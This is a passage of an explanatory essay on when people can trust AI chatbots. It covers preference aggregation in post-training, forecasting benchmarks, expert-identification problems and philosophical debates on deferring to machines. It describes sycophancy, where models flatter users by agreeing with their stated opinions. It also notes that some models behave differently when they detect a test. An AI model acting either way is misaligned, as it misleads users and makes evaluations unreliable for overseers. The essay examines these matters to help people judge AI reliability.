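Post-training pools judgements more directly, because developers combine raters' choices between answers into a single set of scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that the standard method amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

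If the reward model scores one answer *d* higher than another, the predicted chance that a rater prefers it is 1/(1 + exp(−*d*)), which is 50% when *d* is 0 and about 73% when *d* is 1. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves that, at the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its possible rivals, equals its actual average win rate. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, ranking answers by score is the same as ranking them by average win rate, which is how Borda count ranks them. The proof assumes unlimited ratings and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

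Suppose someone asks whether to forgive their brother, and 100 raters compare three answers. The plain answer is to ring him. The balanced answer sets out considerations on both sides, and the padded answer does the same in twice as many words. Sixty raters prefer plain to balanced and balanced to padded. The other forty prefer balanced to padded and padded to plain. The plain answer wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. The balanced answer wins 40% against the plain one and 100% against the padded one. Its average of 70% gives it the highest score, even though most raters prefer the plain answer.

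Without the padded answer in the set, the plain answer would have won by 60 to 40. Halpern and colleagues point out that models generate many near-copies of the same answer, so the number of rewordings in the sample can affect the result. They also note that many developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice. This produces a different rule, called Copeland, which counts how many rivals each answer beats, and the plain answer wins under it. Raters could also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the sixty who like the plain answer pretended to prefer the padded answer to the balanced one, the balanced answer's average would fall to 40% and the plain answer would win.

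*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every way of training on preferences contains some rule for making collective decisions. The Borda count favours answers that are broadly acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate, and its critics have long complained that this rewards blandness.

Comparisons also leave out how much an answer matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college application chatbot whose users mostly have well-off parents. Those users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so their ratings train the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that mentioning the grant makes an answer 1 point worse for 80% of users and 20 points better for the rest. Mentioning it would then benefit users by 3.2 points on average, but 80% of them would prefer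 the answer that leaves it out. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They add that giving less weight to strong preferences can be good, because catering to the people with the most extreme ones could be dangerous.

They also tested what happens when real ratings mix two standards. In one half of a public data set, raters had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the more harmless one. The researchers then gave reward models pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. A model trained only on the harmlessness ratings scored the harmful answer higher 4% of the time, one trained only on the helpfulness ratings 52%, and one trained on both 25%. No rater had chosen the combined model's compromise between the two sets of instructions.

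How serious this is depends on why raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that if raters differ only through random error that affects every answer alike, the reward model does rank answers by average benefit. This condition may roughly hold for pharmacists rating answers about grapefruit, but it is unlikely to hold for people rating advice about forgiveness, because they want different things.

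Real reward models must also score answers that nobody has rated, so they can't adjust each score separately. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can lead a reward model to prefer the worse of two answers even when every rater agrees which is better. The proof shows only that such cases exist, and according to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), later work found that reweighting the comparisons can prevent them. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes training that reflects groups in proportion to their size instead of picking a single winner. This represents a divided public more faithfully, but if a model does it by varying its answers, the answer each person gets depends partly on chance, and it is odd to defer to an answer chosen that way.

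### How raters, owners and users shape the answer

Post-training can also let a moderate preference among raters reverse a large majority in the text a model learned from. In the textbook version, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(*βr*), where *r* is its score and *β* controls how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose a model, reflecting that text, would answer some question bluntly 90% of the time and diplomatically 10% of the time, but 73% of raters prefer the diplomatic answer, which makes its score 1 higher. After post-training, the model will give the diplomatic answer about 23% of the time if *β* is 1, and about 94% of the time if *β* is 5.

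Overriding what a model learned from its training text can improve its answers. Collins and Thorne asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, and all of them correctly said no. The answers did not show whether the models had learned the scientific consensus from their training text or developers had added the answer by hand. Collins and Thorne agree with the answer but compare such overrides to Orwell's Ministry of Truth, because a company could use the same method to add a falsehood. They plan to keep asking the question to see whether American politics changes the reply.

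A company's influence is easier to notice when its chatbot differs from others. According to the Aeon essay, ChatGPT answers controversial questions as if lawyers and HR staff had drafted the reply, while Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, may offer sarcasm and politics that Musk's social circle would like. This is one user's impression, but if two companies train on much of the same public text and their chatbots still differ politically, the most likely explanation is what each company did with the text and the model.

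The person asking can influence the answer too, since a model may tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *RLHS* (2025) traces a closely related problem to the timing of feedback. Raters usually judge an answer before they know how things will turn out, so training can reward answers that are pleasing but inaccurate. The paper proposes simulating what happens after someone acts on the answer and only then asking for a rating. In its experiments, training on these later ratings served users' interests better than training on immediate feedback did, although the comparison used AI feedback instead of human ratings.

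Chatbot users often reveal their own opinion when they ask a question, whereas the visitors at Plymouth had no idea what weight Galton was hoping for. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when people ask neutrally, but when they reveal their opinion, it agrees with them automatically in 30% of cases and otherwise answers as it would to a neutral question. The woman writes that a little grapefruit is surely fine. If she is right, the model agrees with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.93. If she is wrong, it agrees with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.37. Its agreement is only about 2.5 times as likely when she is right as when she is wrong, compared with 9 times for a model that ignores her opinion. Disagreement is still 9 times as likely when she is wrong, because flattery never produces it. She should give much less weight to a yes from this model than to a no.

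### Answers that nobody gave

When developers train a model on tasks that a program can check, the training favours methods that work, whether or not they are popular, so some of the model's answers don't come from pooling opinions. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at one kind of math problem. In 900 of them it uses the standard textbook method, which works only 1% of the time on these problems, and in 100 it tries an unusual method that works half the time. A vote among the attempts would favour the textbook method by nine to one, but the program passes only 9 textbook attempts and 50 unusual ones. If the model learns to imitate its successes, about 85% of its next attempts will use the unusual method. After many rounds, it may rely on methods that were very rare in human writing, or that combine steps in ways nobody had tried. The process still needs a first success, which pretraining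 on human text makes much more likely.

Collins and Thorne insist that the intelligence is in the humans, but they make an exception for what they call hypernormal science. Their example is molecular biology, where researchers agree so completely on methods that progress consists of solving many set puzzles. They see no reason machines that can master games with fixed rules shouldn't contribute there. Farrell and colleagues' comparison with a summary fits such cases poorly, because a summary of human writing wouldn't contain a solution no human had written.

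A solution of this kind is credible because it passed a good check. But the same chatbot may have learned to prove theorems this way while its advice about forgiving a brother still comes from forum posts and the preferences of the people who rated its answers.

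## How could anyone tell that the machine deserves trust?

The woman in the grapefruit example can't check the chatbot's pharmacology, so she has to judge whether to trust it without judging its answer. Socrates raises a similar problem in Plato's *Charmides*, where he wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the problem a modern form, in which a novice has to choose between two supposed experts who disagree. The novice has no opinions on the subject that she is willing to rely on, but she may have five kinds of evidence about the experts: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

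People now face the same choice between chatbots, which the philosopher Rico Hauswald calls the "subject/2-AI" problem. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, recommends reasoning about AI systems as if they were human witnesses, even if they have no beliefs or intentions. The analogy is useful as long as we notice where it fails, and it fails in some way for each of Goldman's five kinds of evidence.

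### Arguments, agreement and credentials

A novice can sometimes learn from an argument that she can't follow. Goldman thinks that if one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, the first probably knows more. He is warier of quick and smooth replies, because well-coached witnesses give those too. A chatbot replies quickly and smoothly whether it is right or wrong, and it nearly always has some answer to an objection, so the woman can't learn much from either sign. She would do better to look for parts of its argument she can check. For example, if the chatbot mentions that the leaflet in the felodipine box warns against grapefruit, she can read the leaflet. The rest of its reasoning is harder to follow, and even experts may not manage it.

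She could also ask a second chatbot. Goldman measures the value of agreement by how much more likely it is when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose the first chatbot is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions like hers. It is then 9 times as likely to say yes when yes is the right answer as when it isn't. If the second chatbot is equally good and makes its mistakes independently, the ratio for both saying yes is 81 (9 × 9). If the second always repeats the first, the ratio stays at 9 because its answer adds no evidence.

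Now suppose the second chatbot agrees with 95% of the first one's correct answers but also with 60% of its wrong ones. Its agreement multiplies the 9 by only 0.95/0.6, which gives about 14. If she had no idea of the answer beforehand, one chatbot would make her 90% sure and two independent ones would make her 99% sure, but these two would make her only 93% sure. Chatbots that learned from much of the same text are likely to resemble this pair.

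Goldman's argument rests on the principle that sources add nothing unless they are independent. In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that this is not true in general. The principle does seem to fail when followers choose their leader carefully, because the number of followers is then some evidence that the leader is reliable. A chatbot's popularity could be similar evidence on subjects where users find out whether its answers were right, but they seldom find that out about drug interactions, for example.

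Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since a pharmacist's degree shows that her examiners thought she knew the subject. A model's equivalent is a pass in a professional exam or a high score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. An exam covers only a sample of a subject, but we accept it because a person who can answer 200 questions on pharmacology has nearly always learned a lot of pharmacology that wasn't in the exam. A model may instead answer correctly because its training text contained the same questions or very similar ones.

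### Track records and calibration

Goldman thinks experts' track records may be a novice's best evidence. He argues that a novice who can't judge an expert's present answers can still check some past ones, because a question can be hard at one time and easy later. Hardly anyone can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will know. Similarly, people who know nothing about air conditioners can see that one has started working again. If someone keeps getting such things right when guesswork would rarely succeed, a novice can infer that they have some special knowledge, even if she doesn't know what it is.

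This method suits AI systems because testers can ask a model thousands of questions under identical conditions. One user's experience is a much poorer guide. In an earlier made-up example, the chatbot was right on 97% of drug questions and the pharmacist on 94%. The woman would have to ask each of them about 400 questions, and then find out the true answers, to be reasonably confident that a difference of that size wasn't luck.

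The source's confidence also matters. A source is calibrated if the things it calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it gives. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

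Suppose it rains on four of the first five days of a month and on one of the next five, and three people have forecast the chance of rain:

| | Days 1–5 (rain on four) | Days 6–10 (rain on one) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Cara | 100% | 0% | 0.20 |

Ann is calibrated, because it rained on half of the days, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Ben and Cara each favored the correct outcome on eight days out of ten. Ben's squared error was 0.04 on those days and 0.64 on the other two, for an average of 0.16. Cara's was 0 on eight days and 1 on two, for an average of 0.20. She scores worse than Ben because she claimed certainty and was wrong one time in five. Under this rule, someone who believes that the chance of rain is 80% can expect the best score by saying 80% rather than exaggerating.

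Nothing on the screen shows which three of the chatbot's 100 answers are wrong, but calibration would help the woman choose which ones to check. Suppose the chatbot was calibrated and gave 99% confidence on 80 answers and 89% on the other 20. We would expect 0.8 mistakes among the 80 and 2.2 among the 20, so she could hope to catch most of the mistakes by ringing the pharmacist about only those 20.

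### How well AI systems forecast

Forecasting is a good test of a source because events later show whether its answers were right. As the research organisation Epoch AI points out, a model also can't have picked up the answer in training if nobody knows it yet.

Superforecasters, people with consistently excellent records in forecasting tournaments, set the hardest human standard. A 2015 study described in the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* found that they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. ForecastBench, a continuously updated benchmark, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two types of question. Dataset questions are about figures such as share prices, and market questions come from prediction platforms, including markets where people bet on events.

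In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. This result doesn't establish that they are equally accurate. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

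Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the conclusion, but its main complaint is easy to confirm. The Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and compares newer systems with them by statistical extrapolation, which it admits grows less reliable over time. According to Good Judgment, those superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams do better than individuals. The Institute planned to collect new predictions in autumn 2026.

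Good Judgment also asks whether the systems forecast or merely copy market prices. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. A pseudonymous reanalysis by Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August 11 had done worse on market questions than the prices they were given. None had clearly beaten the prices once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A system that copied prices would match the market's excellent record, but it would add no information for anyone who could already see the price.

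The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) avoids the problem of an old human baseline by running tournaments in which AI systems and professional forecasters answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average score per question of a team of the ten best bots against a team of professionals, where 0 means that they did equally well:

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
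|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Human professionals still took the top four individual places and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Adding weaker voters to a strong group made it worse, as it did with the pharmacist and her two friends.

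On September 5, 2026, an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times, AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, with humans third and fourth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, likened AI's recent tournament successes to exhibition results because the tournaments are not strict head-to-head contests. Luck also affects who wins in a large field more than it affects a whole team's average. One developer at that company turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on a prediction market, but the company's system didn't make the top five in the Cup.

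The evidence as a whole suggests that by late 2026 the best AI systems could forecast short-term public events about as well as the best people, but it does not show that they were better.

### From checked questions to unchecked ones

People most need to defer on questions that they can't check. To get from a good record to trust on such a question, we need an argument like this:

1. The system's score on the checked questions measures its ability to answer them.
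2. The system that answers the new question is the one that earned the score, and it works in the same way.
3. The new question is like the checked ones in whatever made the system succeed on them.
4. The new question has an answer that is correct whatever people think of it.

Therefore the system is probably about as reliable on the new question.

A test score can overstate a model's ability if some answers leaked. Suppose a model has seen the answers to 40 questions on a test of 100, gets all of those right, and scores 88. It got 48 of the other 60, so its score on fresh questions would be nearer 80%. Mistakes in the answer key distort scores too. If the testers recorded the wrong answer to 10 questions, a perfect model would score 90, and a model that scored 95 must have given the same wrong answer as the testers at least five times. Forecasting questions prevent leaks only if the system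 answers before the event. A system that forecasts past events for practice may find a newspaper article reporting the result.

The tested system is also often different from the one people use. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that the top forecasters are usually specialised products from startups, and estimates that general chatbots are about six months behind them. Companies also replace their models, and each new version needs its own track record. Some models behave differently when they detect signs of a test, so test results may not predict how they behave elsewhere.

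The hardest part is showing that the new questions are like the old ones. Someone who has predicted many eclipses correctly probably understands how the Sun, Earth and Moon move, so we can trust their prediction of the next one. This inference depends on being able to explain the earlier successes. If a system has succeeded by copying prediction market prices, its record is no reason to trust it on a question that nobody bets on.

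Even within forecasting, success on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year before the article appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a certain party won an election. Policy-makers usually want to know whether the party's victory would *cause* a crash, which is harder still. A bad economy might both help the party win and lead to the crash. We never see what would have happened if the other party had won, so no outcome can settle the question. To get around this, the Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. Experts think this may show how much harder causal questions are than ordinary ones, although forecasting a game is easier than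 forecasting the world.

Accuracy can also depend on the subject. Top forecasters, both human and AI, have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. They usually start from how often something has happened in the past and adjust a little, which may work badly in a field that changes so fast. But advances in different AI abilities tend to come together, so the underestimates could also reflect one big mistake rather than several separate ones.

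Long-range forecasts are harder to check because people have to wait for the answers. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a forecasting system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system gave a 7% chance. Nobody can score that answer for years, and according to the system's output, the country lacks the routine records needed to measure the change. Even a clear result would be little evidence of the system's accuracy, because something with a 7% chance sometimes happens. Only a large set of such forecasts could show whether the system was calibrated. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions with known outcomes are mostly those with the shortest time horizons.

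The question of whether to forgive a brother may have no correct answer independent of what people think. Testers could ask people who took the chatbot's advice whether they were glad a year later, but someone can be glad of a decision that was unfair to their brother. For drug interactions, testers don't need to infer the chatbot's reliability from its forecasting, because they can ask it about interactions that pharmacologists have already established. Where the inference from forecasting fails, we lack that reason to think the chatbot reliable, but the failure doesn't show that it is unreliable.

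### What the maker wants

Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports on research sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% for research sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have paid mainly for studies of drugs they expected to do well, so the difference doesn't prove that their reports were wrong. But a favourable report is weak evidence when its source hardly ever gives an unfavourable one, and so is agreement from a chatbot that flatters its users.

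If a chatbot has no interests of its own, the relevant interests are its maker's. A source can be reliable even if its maker's interests conflict with the user's. A bookmaker hopes his customers will lose, but his odds are a good guide to which horse will win, because he loses money if they are badly wrong. Shared interests don't guarantee reliability either, since a devoted mother can give her son terrible medical advice. Interests can also affect answers in ways that an accuracy test misses. A navigation app could be right about every road while its maker takes money to send drivers past certain restaurants.

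A track record covers only the conditions in which people checked the answers. The maker's interests are evidence about how the source will behave in other conditions. But a company has a stronger reason to avoid mistakes that its customers will notice than ones they won't, so its interests tend to match the user's most closely on questions the user could check anyway. On questions that are hard to check, such as whether to forgive a brother, the company may gain more from a pleasing answer than from a good one. This is less worrying if the company can't predict which mistakes will come to light, or if one scandal would drive away customers for everything else it sells.

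Goldman worries more about biases that affect a whole field, because a novice can't escape them by asking another expert. If every AI company makes more money when people keep chatting, switching chatbots may not help. The chatbots could also agree with one another because the same commercial pressure shaped them all.

### What independent evaluation could add

An ordinary user can't ask 400 questions and look up the answers, but an evaluator can. Independent evaluators could write new questions and keep them secret, test the version that the public uses, and publish the failures along with the successes. They could report how well calibrated a model is on each subject and compare it with the sources people would otherwise use, which for the woman means her pharmacist. None of this is in a company's interest if the results are bad, so outside evaluation is valuable.

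Rare mistakes would still be hard to rule out. A model that makes a dangerous mistake on 1% of drug questions has about a 5% chance of answering 300 randomly chosen drug questions without a dangerous mistake. An evaluator who found no dangerous mistakes in 300 questions could therefore be fairly confident only that the rate was below 1%. At a rate of 1%, a chatbot that answered a million such questions a day would make 10,000 dangerous mistakes every day.

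Users would also have to decide which evaluators to trust. Someone who reads both the Forecasting Research Institute and Good Judgment on whether AI has caught up with superforecasters is back in the position of Goldman's novice. Choosing among evaluators is easier, though, because there are far fewer of them than there are questions, and they can publish their methods for others to check. Dominus published the code behind the ForecastBench reanalysis, so other people can rerun it without knowing who Dominus is.

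An evaluator can only report how often a model is right on a certain kind of question, and the user has to recognise which kind she is asking. If the woman who asked about grapefruit and felodipine forgot to mention another drug her father takes, even an accurate figure for questions about two substances could make her too confident in the answer.

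## If the machine is more reliable than you, should you set your own reasons aside?

If evaluators establish that a chatbot is more accurate than the woman on questions about drugs, premise 3 of the argument for deference implies that she should defer to it unless she can reasonably reach a better judge. She could defer by letting the chatbot's answer replace everything she already thought about grapefruit, or by treating it as one strong reason to weigh with the others she has.

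### Can a machine be an epistemic authority?

Some accounts require an epistemic authority to have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them, which may rule out every existing machine. Hauswald defends a functional account, on which an authority only needs to be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. Lange uses this account to argue that some AI systems are what he calls artificial epistemic authorities, because they give information and advice much as human authorities do and are more accurate in some narrow fields. He finds this argument so compelling that he counts it as a reason to reject accounts that require beliefs.

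In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) disagree. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the knower's intellectual abilities, and argue that expertise requires a kind of understanding that AI systems lack. In their view, a person who uses an AI system well can form a hybrid with it that can be both an expert and an authority. That fits a pharmacist who knows when to doubt her software, but it doesn't help the woman much, because she lacks the knowledge to form such a hybrid and still has to decide what to do with the chatbot's answer.

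A machine that isn't an expert may still be an authority. In *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) gives the example of a grandmother who is no expert on fish but is an authority for her grandchild on how they breathe. Expertise requires a large body of knowledge, while authority depends on how much better placed one party is than the other. Ferrario and his co-authors do allow AI a weak kind of authority in certain contexts, according to *New Publication*, an announcement from IBME, a bioethics institute in Zurich.

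Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, objects that language models can't be authorities if nobody can hold them accountable. A patient harmed by bad advice has good reason to want someone to answer for it, and that is a reason to make companies liable for their chatbots' mistakes. But it doesn't change how often the chatbot is right. Bell complains that revising concepts like authority to suit AI does little to solve the important questions, and that seems correct for deference. The arguments below require only that the source be clearly more accurate than the person consulting it. The gap must be substantial, though. As Jäger notes, we wouldn't normally call someone who is right 80% of the time an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

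### Pre-emption and the track record

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a political authority's commands replace our own reasons for acting, and Linda Zagzebski extended this idea, called pre-emption, to belief. A driver who accepts the authority of traffic law stops at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing her hurry against the risk of a fine. Similarly, Zagzebski thinks an epistemic authority's verdict should replace a person's other reasons on the question. The person may still be aware of those reasons, but they no longer count towards what she believes.

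Arnon Keren defends pre-emption by arguing that trusting someone's word means lowering your guard, and that you haven't lowered it if you keep checking that word against your own reasons. This is close to Nguyen's idea of trust as an unquestioning attitude. Jäger replies that people can lower their guard without dropping it completely, and that Keren describes what trust involves but doesn't show when it is rational.

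Raz's own argument concerns track records. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes it at length before criticising it. Raz imagines being wrong more often than some authority. He makes up his own mind first, and when he disagrees with the authority, he gives its answer some extra weight. When he ends up agreeing with the authority, he makes mistakes at its rate, but when he still disagrees, he makes them at his own higher rate. He can therefore match the authority's reliability only by following it every time.

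To put numbers on this, suppose a nurse and a chatbot answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about drug interactions. Yes and no are equally likely to be correct. The chatbot is right 90% of the time, the nurse is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. On average, the results look like this:

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse right | 63 | 7 |
| Nurse wrong | 27 | 3 |

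If the nurse always adopts the chatbot's answer, she gets 90 right. If she overrules it in a random half of their 34 disagreements, she gets only 80 right, which is the 63 that both got right plus half of the 34. She is right 70% of the time overall, but only about 21% of the time when the chatbot disagrees with her.

Zagzebski also appeals to experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red light flashes otherwise. Rats learn to choose green every time, so they are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). But the people had no information about which flashes would be red. The nurse often knows something about the question in front of her, so her disagreements with the chatbot need not be like random guesses.

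### What your own view still adds

Given the figures in the table, the nurse should adopt the chatbot's answer every time, but she should still use her own to judge how sure to be. The two are right in 63 of the 66 cases where they agree (about 95%), while the chatbot is right in 27 of the 34 where they disagree (about 79%). Lackey points out that a person could weigh an authority's verdict and still always follow it, if she gave it enough weight, and the chatbot's answer deserves that much weight here.

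This makes her opinion useful even though it is worse than the chatbot's. Seven of the chatbot's ten mistakes are among the 34 disagreements. If she took those 34 questions to a pharmacist who was always right, she would end up with 97 correct answers. Asking about 34 random questions would catch only three or four mistakes.

Lange and Lackey both defend the total evidence view, on which an authority's verdict is a weighty reason that people should combine with their other reasons. But those other reasons don't always add anything. Suppose the nurse learned from the same sources as the chatbot, and that out of 100 questions, the chatbot gets 10 wrong and she gets those 10 and 20 others wrong. They disagree only about those 20, and the chatbot is right about all of them. They agree on the other 80, including the 10 they both get wrong, so an answer they agree on is only 87.5% likely to be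 right. Her agreement should then make her slightly less confident than the chatbot's 90% record alone would.

Pre-emptionists also have a better argument than the one from track records. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann describes a man who sees widgets that look red and then learns that a red light is shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but the way they look is no longer evidence that they are. Philosophers call what he learns an undercutting defeater, as opposed to a rebutting defeater, which is evidence for the opposite conclusion. Grundmann, who developed this version of pre-emption with Jan Constantin, thinks an expert's verdict undercuts a layperson's own reasons in the same way.

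Suppose a pharmacologist who has considered all the evidence is 80% sure that two drugs interact. A layperson has read one of the same studies, adds it to the pharmacologist's verdict, and becomes 85% sure. She has counted the study twice. She also has good reason to think 80% reflects the evidence better than 85%, so preferring her own figure would be irrational. Lackey answers that she could give the verdict enough weight to end up at exactly 80%. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, replies that giving her own reason any weight would move her at least slightly away from 80%.

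Whether this argument applies to the nurse depends on how much the chatbot's answer already takes into account. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, she can't tell from a bare "yes" whether this question was an easy one, and her own opinion is some evidence about that. But if the chatbot gave a calibrated probability for each question, and that probability already reflected everything she knew, her opinion would add nothing and she would be right to ignore it.

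### When to overrule the machine

So far we have assumed that the nurse is equally reliable on every question, but most people know some things better than others. Suppose she is right 95% of the time about the drugs her ward uses every day, while the chatbot is still right 90% of the time. When they disagree about one of these drugs, the odds are 0.95 × 0.1 to 0.05 × 0.9, or about two to one, in her favour. She should therefore overrule the chatbot about these drugs but still follow it on other questions.

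Lackey thinks exceptions like this defeat the track-record argument. She suggests following an authority unless you are certain it is wrong, or unless you *know* it is wrong, and argues that either policy would be better than always following it. Hexsel replies that being certain doesn't make a layperson more likely than the authority to be right. He cites Grundmann's observation that laypeople are quite often certain of falsehoods, and adds that their certainty often comes from their ignorance. Someone who followed the second policy correctly would never overrule the authority when it was right, because nobody can know something false. But people can't always tell whether they know something or are merely sure of it.

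In the first example, the nurse disagrees with the chatbot in 34 cases and is right in 7 of them. Suppose she feels certain in 5 of those 7 cases and in 9 of the 27 in which she is wrong. If she overrules the chatbot whenever she feels certain, she gains 5 correct answers and loses 9, which leaves her with 86. If she feels certain in only 2 of the 27, she ends up with 93. Overruling the chatbot improves her results only if she is nearly four times as likely to feel certain when she is right as when she is wrong (27/7). If the chatbot were right 99% of the time, she would have to be more than 40 times as likely.

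People may also be bad at weighing evidence. Lackey, although she rejects pre-emption, describes someone who knows they are poor at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is excellent at it. If they weigh the colleague's word against their own impressions, they may still trust their impressions more, and sexism may also distort their weighing. The total evidence view is about what someone who weighs evidence correctly should believe. It doesn't imply that everyone should try to weigh it, because some people would get better results from a cruder rule.

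A hospital could find out which rule suits the nurse by having her write down her answers, and how sure she is of each, before she sees the chatbot's. After a few hundred questions, it could check how often she was right when she disagreed with the chatbot and felt certain. She might do well on her ward's usual drugs and badly on everything else, and knowing this would be a better guide to when she should overrule the chatbot than a general policy.

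### What pre-emption might cost

Lange raises three objections to pre-emption and thinks that AI strengthens each one. One is that pre-emption encourages uncritical deference, though authorities make mistakes and may not have considered everything a layperson knows. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should fly a certain route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet, gave no reasons and took off. Bocheński followed, but he couldn't tell whether the instructor had considered his reasons. Lange worries that an AI system's successes will lead users to assume it has already considered their reasons.

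Grundmann's version of pre-emption partly answers this objection. It requires people to set aside a reason only if it belongs to the expert's field and they have no grounds to think the expert has missed it. We can usually assume that Einstein had considered a schoolgirl's everyday experience of simultaneous events. A chatbot has probably learned from far more pharmacology than the woman could tell it, but it may have only one sentence about her father. So she may keep using what she knows about him while setting aside what she half remembers about grapefruit.

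The implications of pre-emption are less clear when an authority's verdict seems absurd. Zagzebski considers a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, and says the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey asks how the verdict could seem absurd to a patient who had set all her other reasons aside. Grundmann answers that reasons can keep their psychological force after they lose their rational force, as an optical illusion still looks convincing to someone who knows about it. But he agrees that the patient can't use medical reasons that the doctor's verdict has undercut. She needs reasons from outside medicine, such as the physical impossibility of swallowing that many pills.

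Grundmann also warns that true claims can seem absurd. Suppose a rope fits tightly around the equator and someone makes it 12 metres longer. Most people expect almost no gap between the rope and the ground, but the gap would be about 1.9 metres all the way round (12/(2π)). Anyone who rejected every absurd-sounding answer would reject this correct one.

Lackey raises the objection from entrenchment. A person raised among white supremacists may sincerely judge that she will do better by adopting their beliefs than by thinking for herself, and pre-emption then seems to make those beliefs rational for her. Lange thinks that AI could trap people more subtly, because it can shape what they see without their noticing and gives few signs that it has gone wrong. Jäger replies that authorities must actually be better placed to find the truth, so racist leaders don't qualify. He admits that this doesn't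 help people who have picked the wrong authority. Weighing the authority's view against the rest of their evidence may not help them either, because if that evidence came from the same community or chatbot, it would probably support the same conclusions.

Lackey later described a more disturbing problem in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*. One of her examples is an American gynaecologist who used his medical authority to assault patients over 30 years. If such a doctor tells a patient that what he is doing is standard practice, pre-emption seems to require her to believe him. Hexsel replies that the patient can reason that he would say this whether or not he was assaulting her, so his saying it is no evidence that he isn't. This reasoning takes no medical knowledge, so his authority doesn't pre-empt it.

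Hexsel is right about what the doctor's assurance is worth once the patient suspects him. But an honest doctor would give the same assurance, and patients are usually right to believe it. This case is different because the patient senses that something is wrong, and that sense may depend partly on what she knows about medical examinations. Defenders of pre-emption must let that knowledge count before she has any other reason to doubt him, which is roughly what Lackey wanted.

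Lange's remaining objection is that pre-emption leaves people without grounds of their own. A doctor who replaces her reasons with an AI system's diagnosis may get no reasons in return, because she can't see what the system relied on. Lackey adds that someone who later stops trusting an authority may have gone years without gathering evidence. Pre-emptionists can reply that setting reasons aside doesn't destroy them, so the doctor can return to them if the system fails. That works for reasons she had when she started using the system, but not for observations she would have made if her judgement had still counted, or for skill she might have kept.

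### Four reasons to withhold deference

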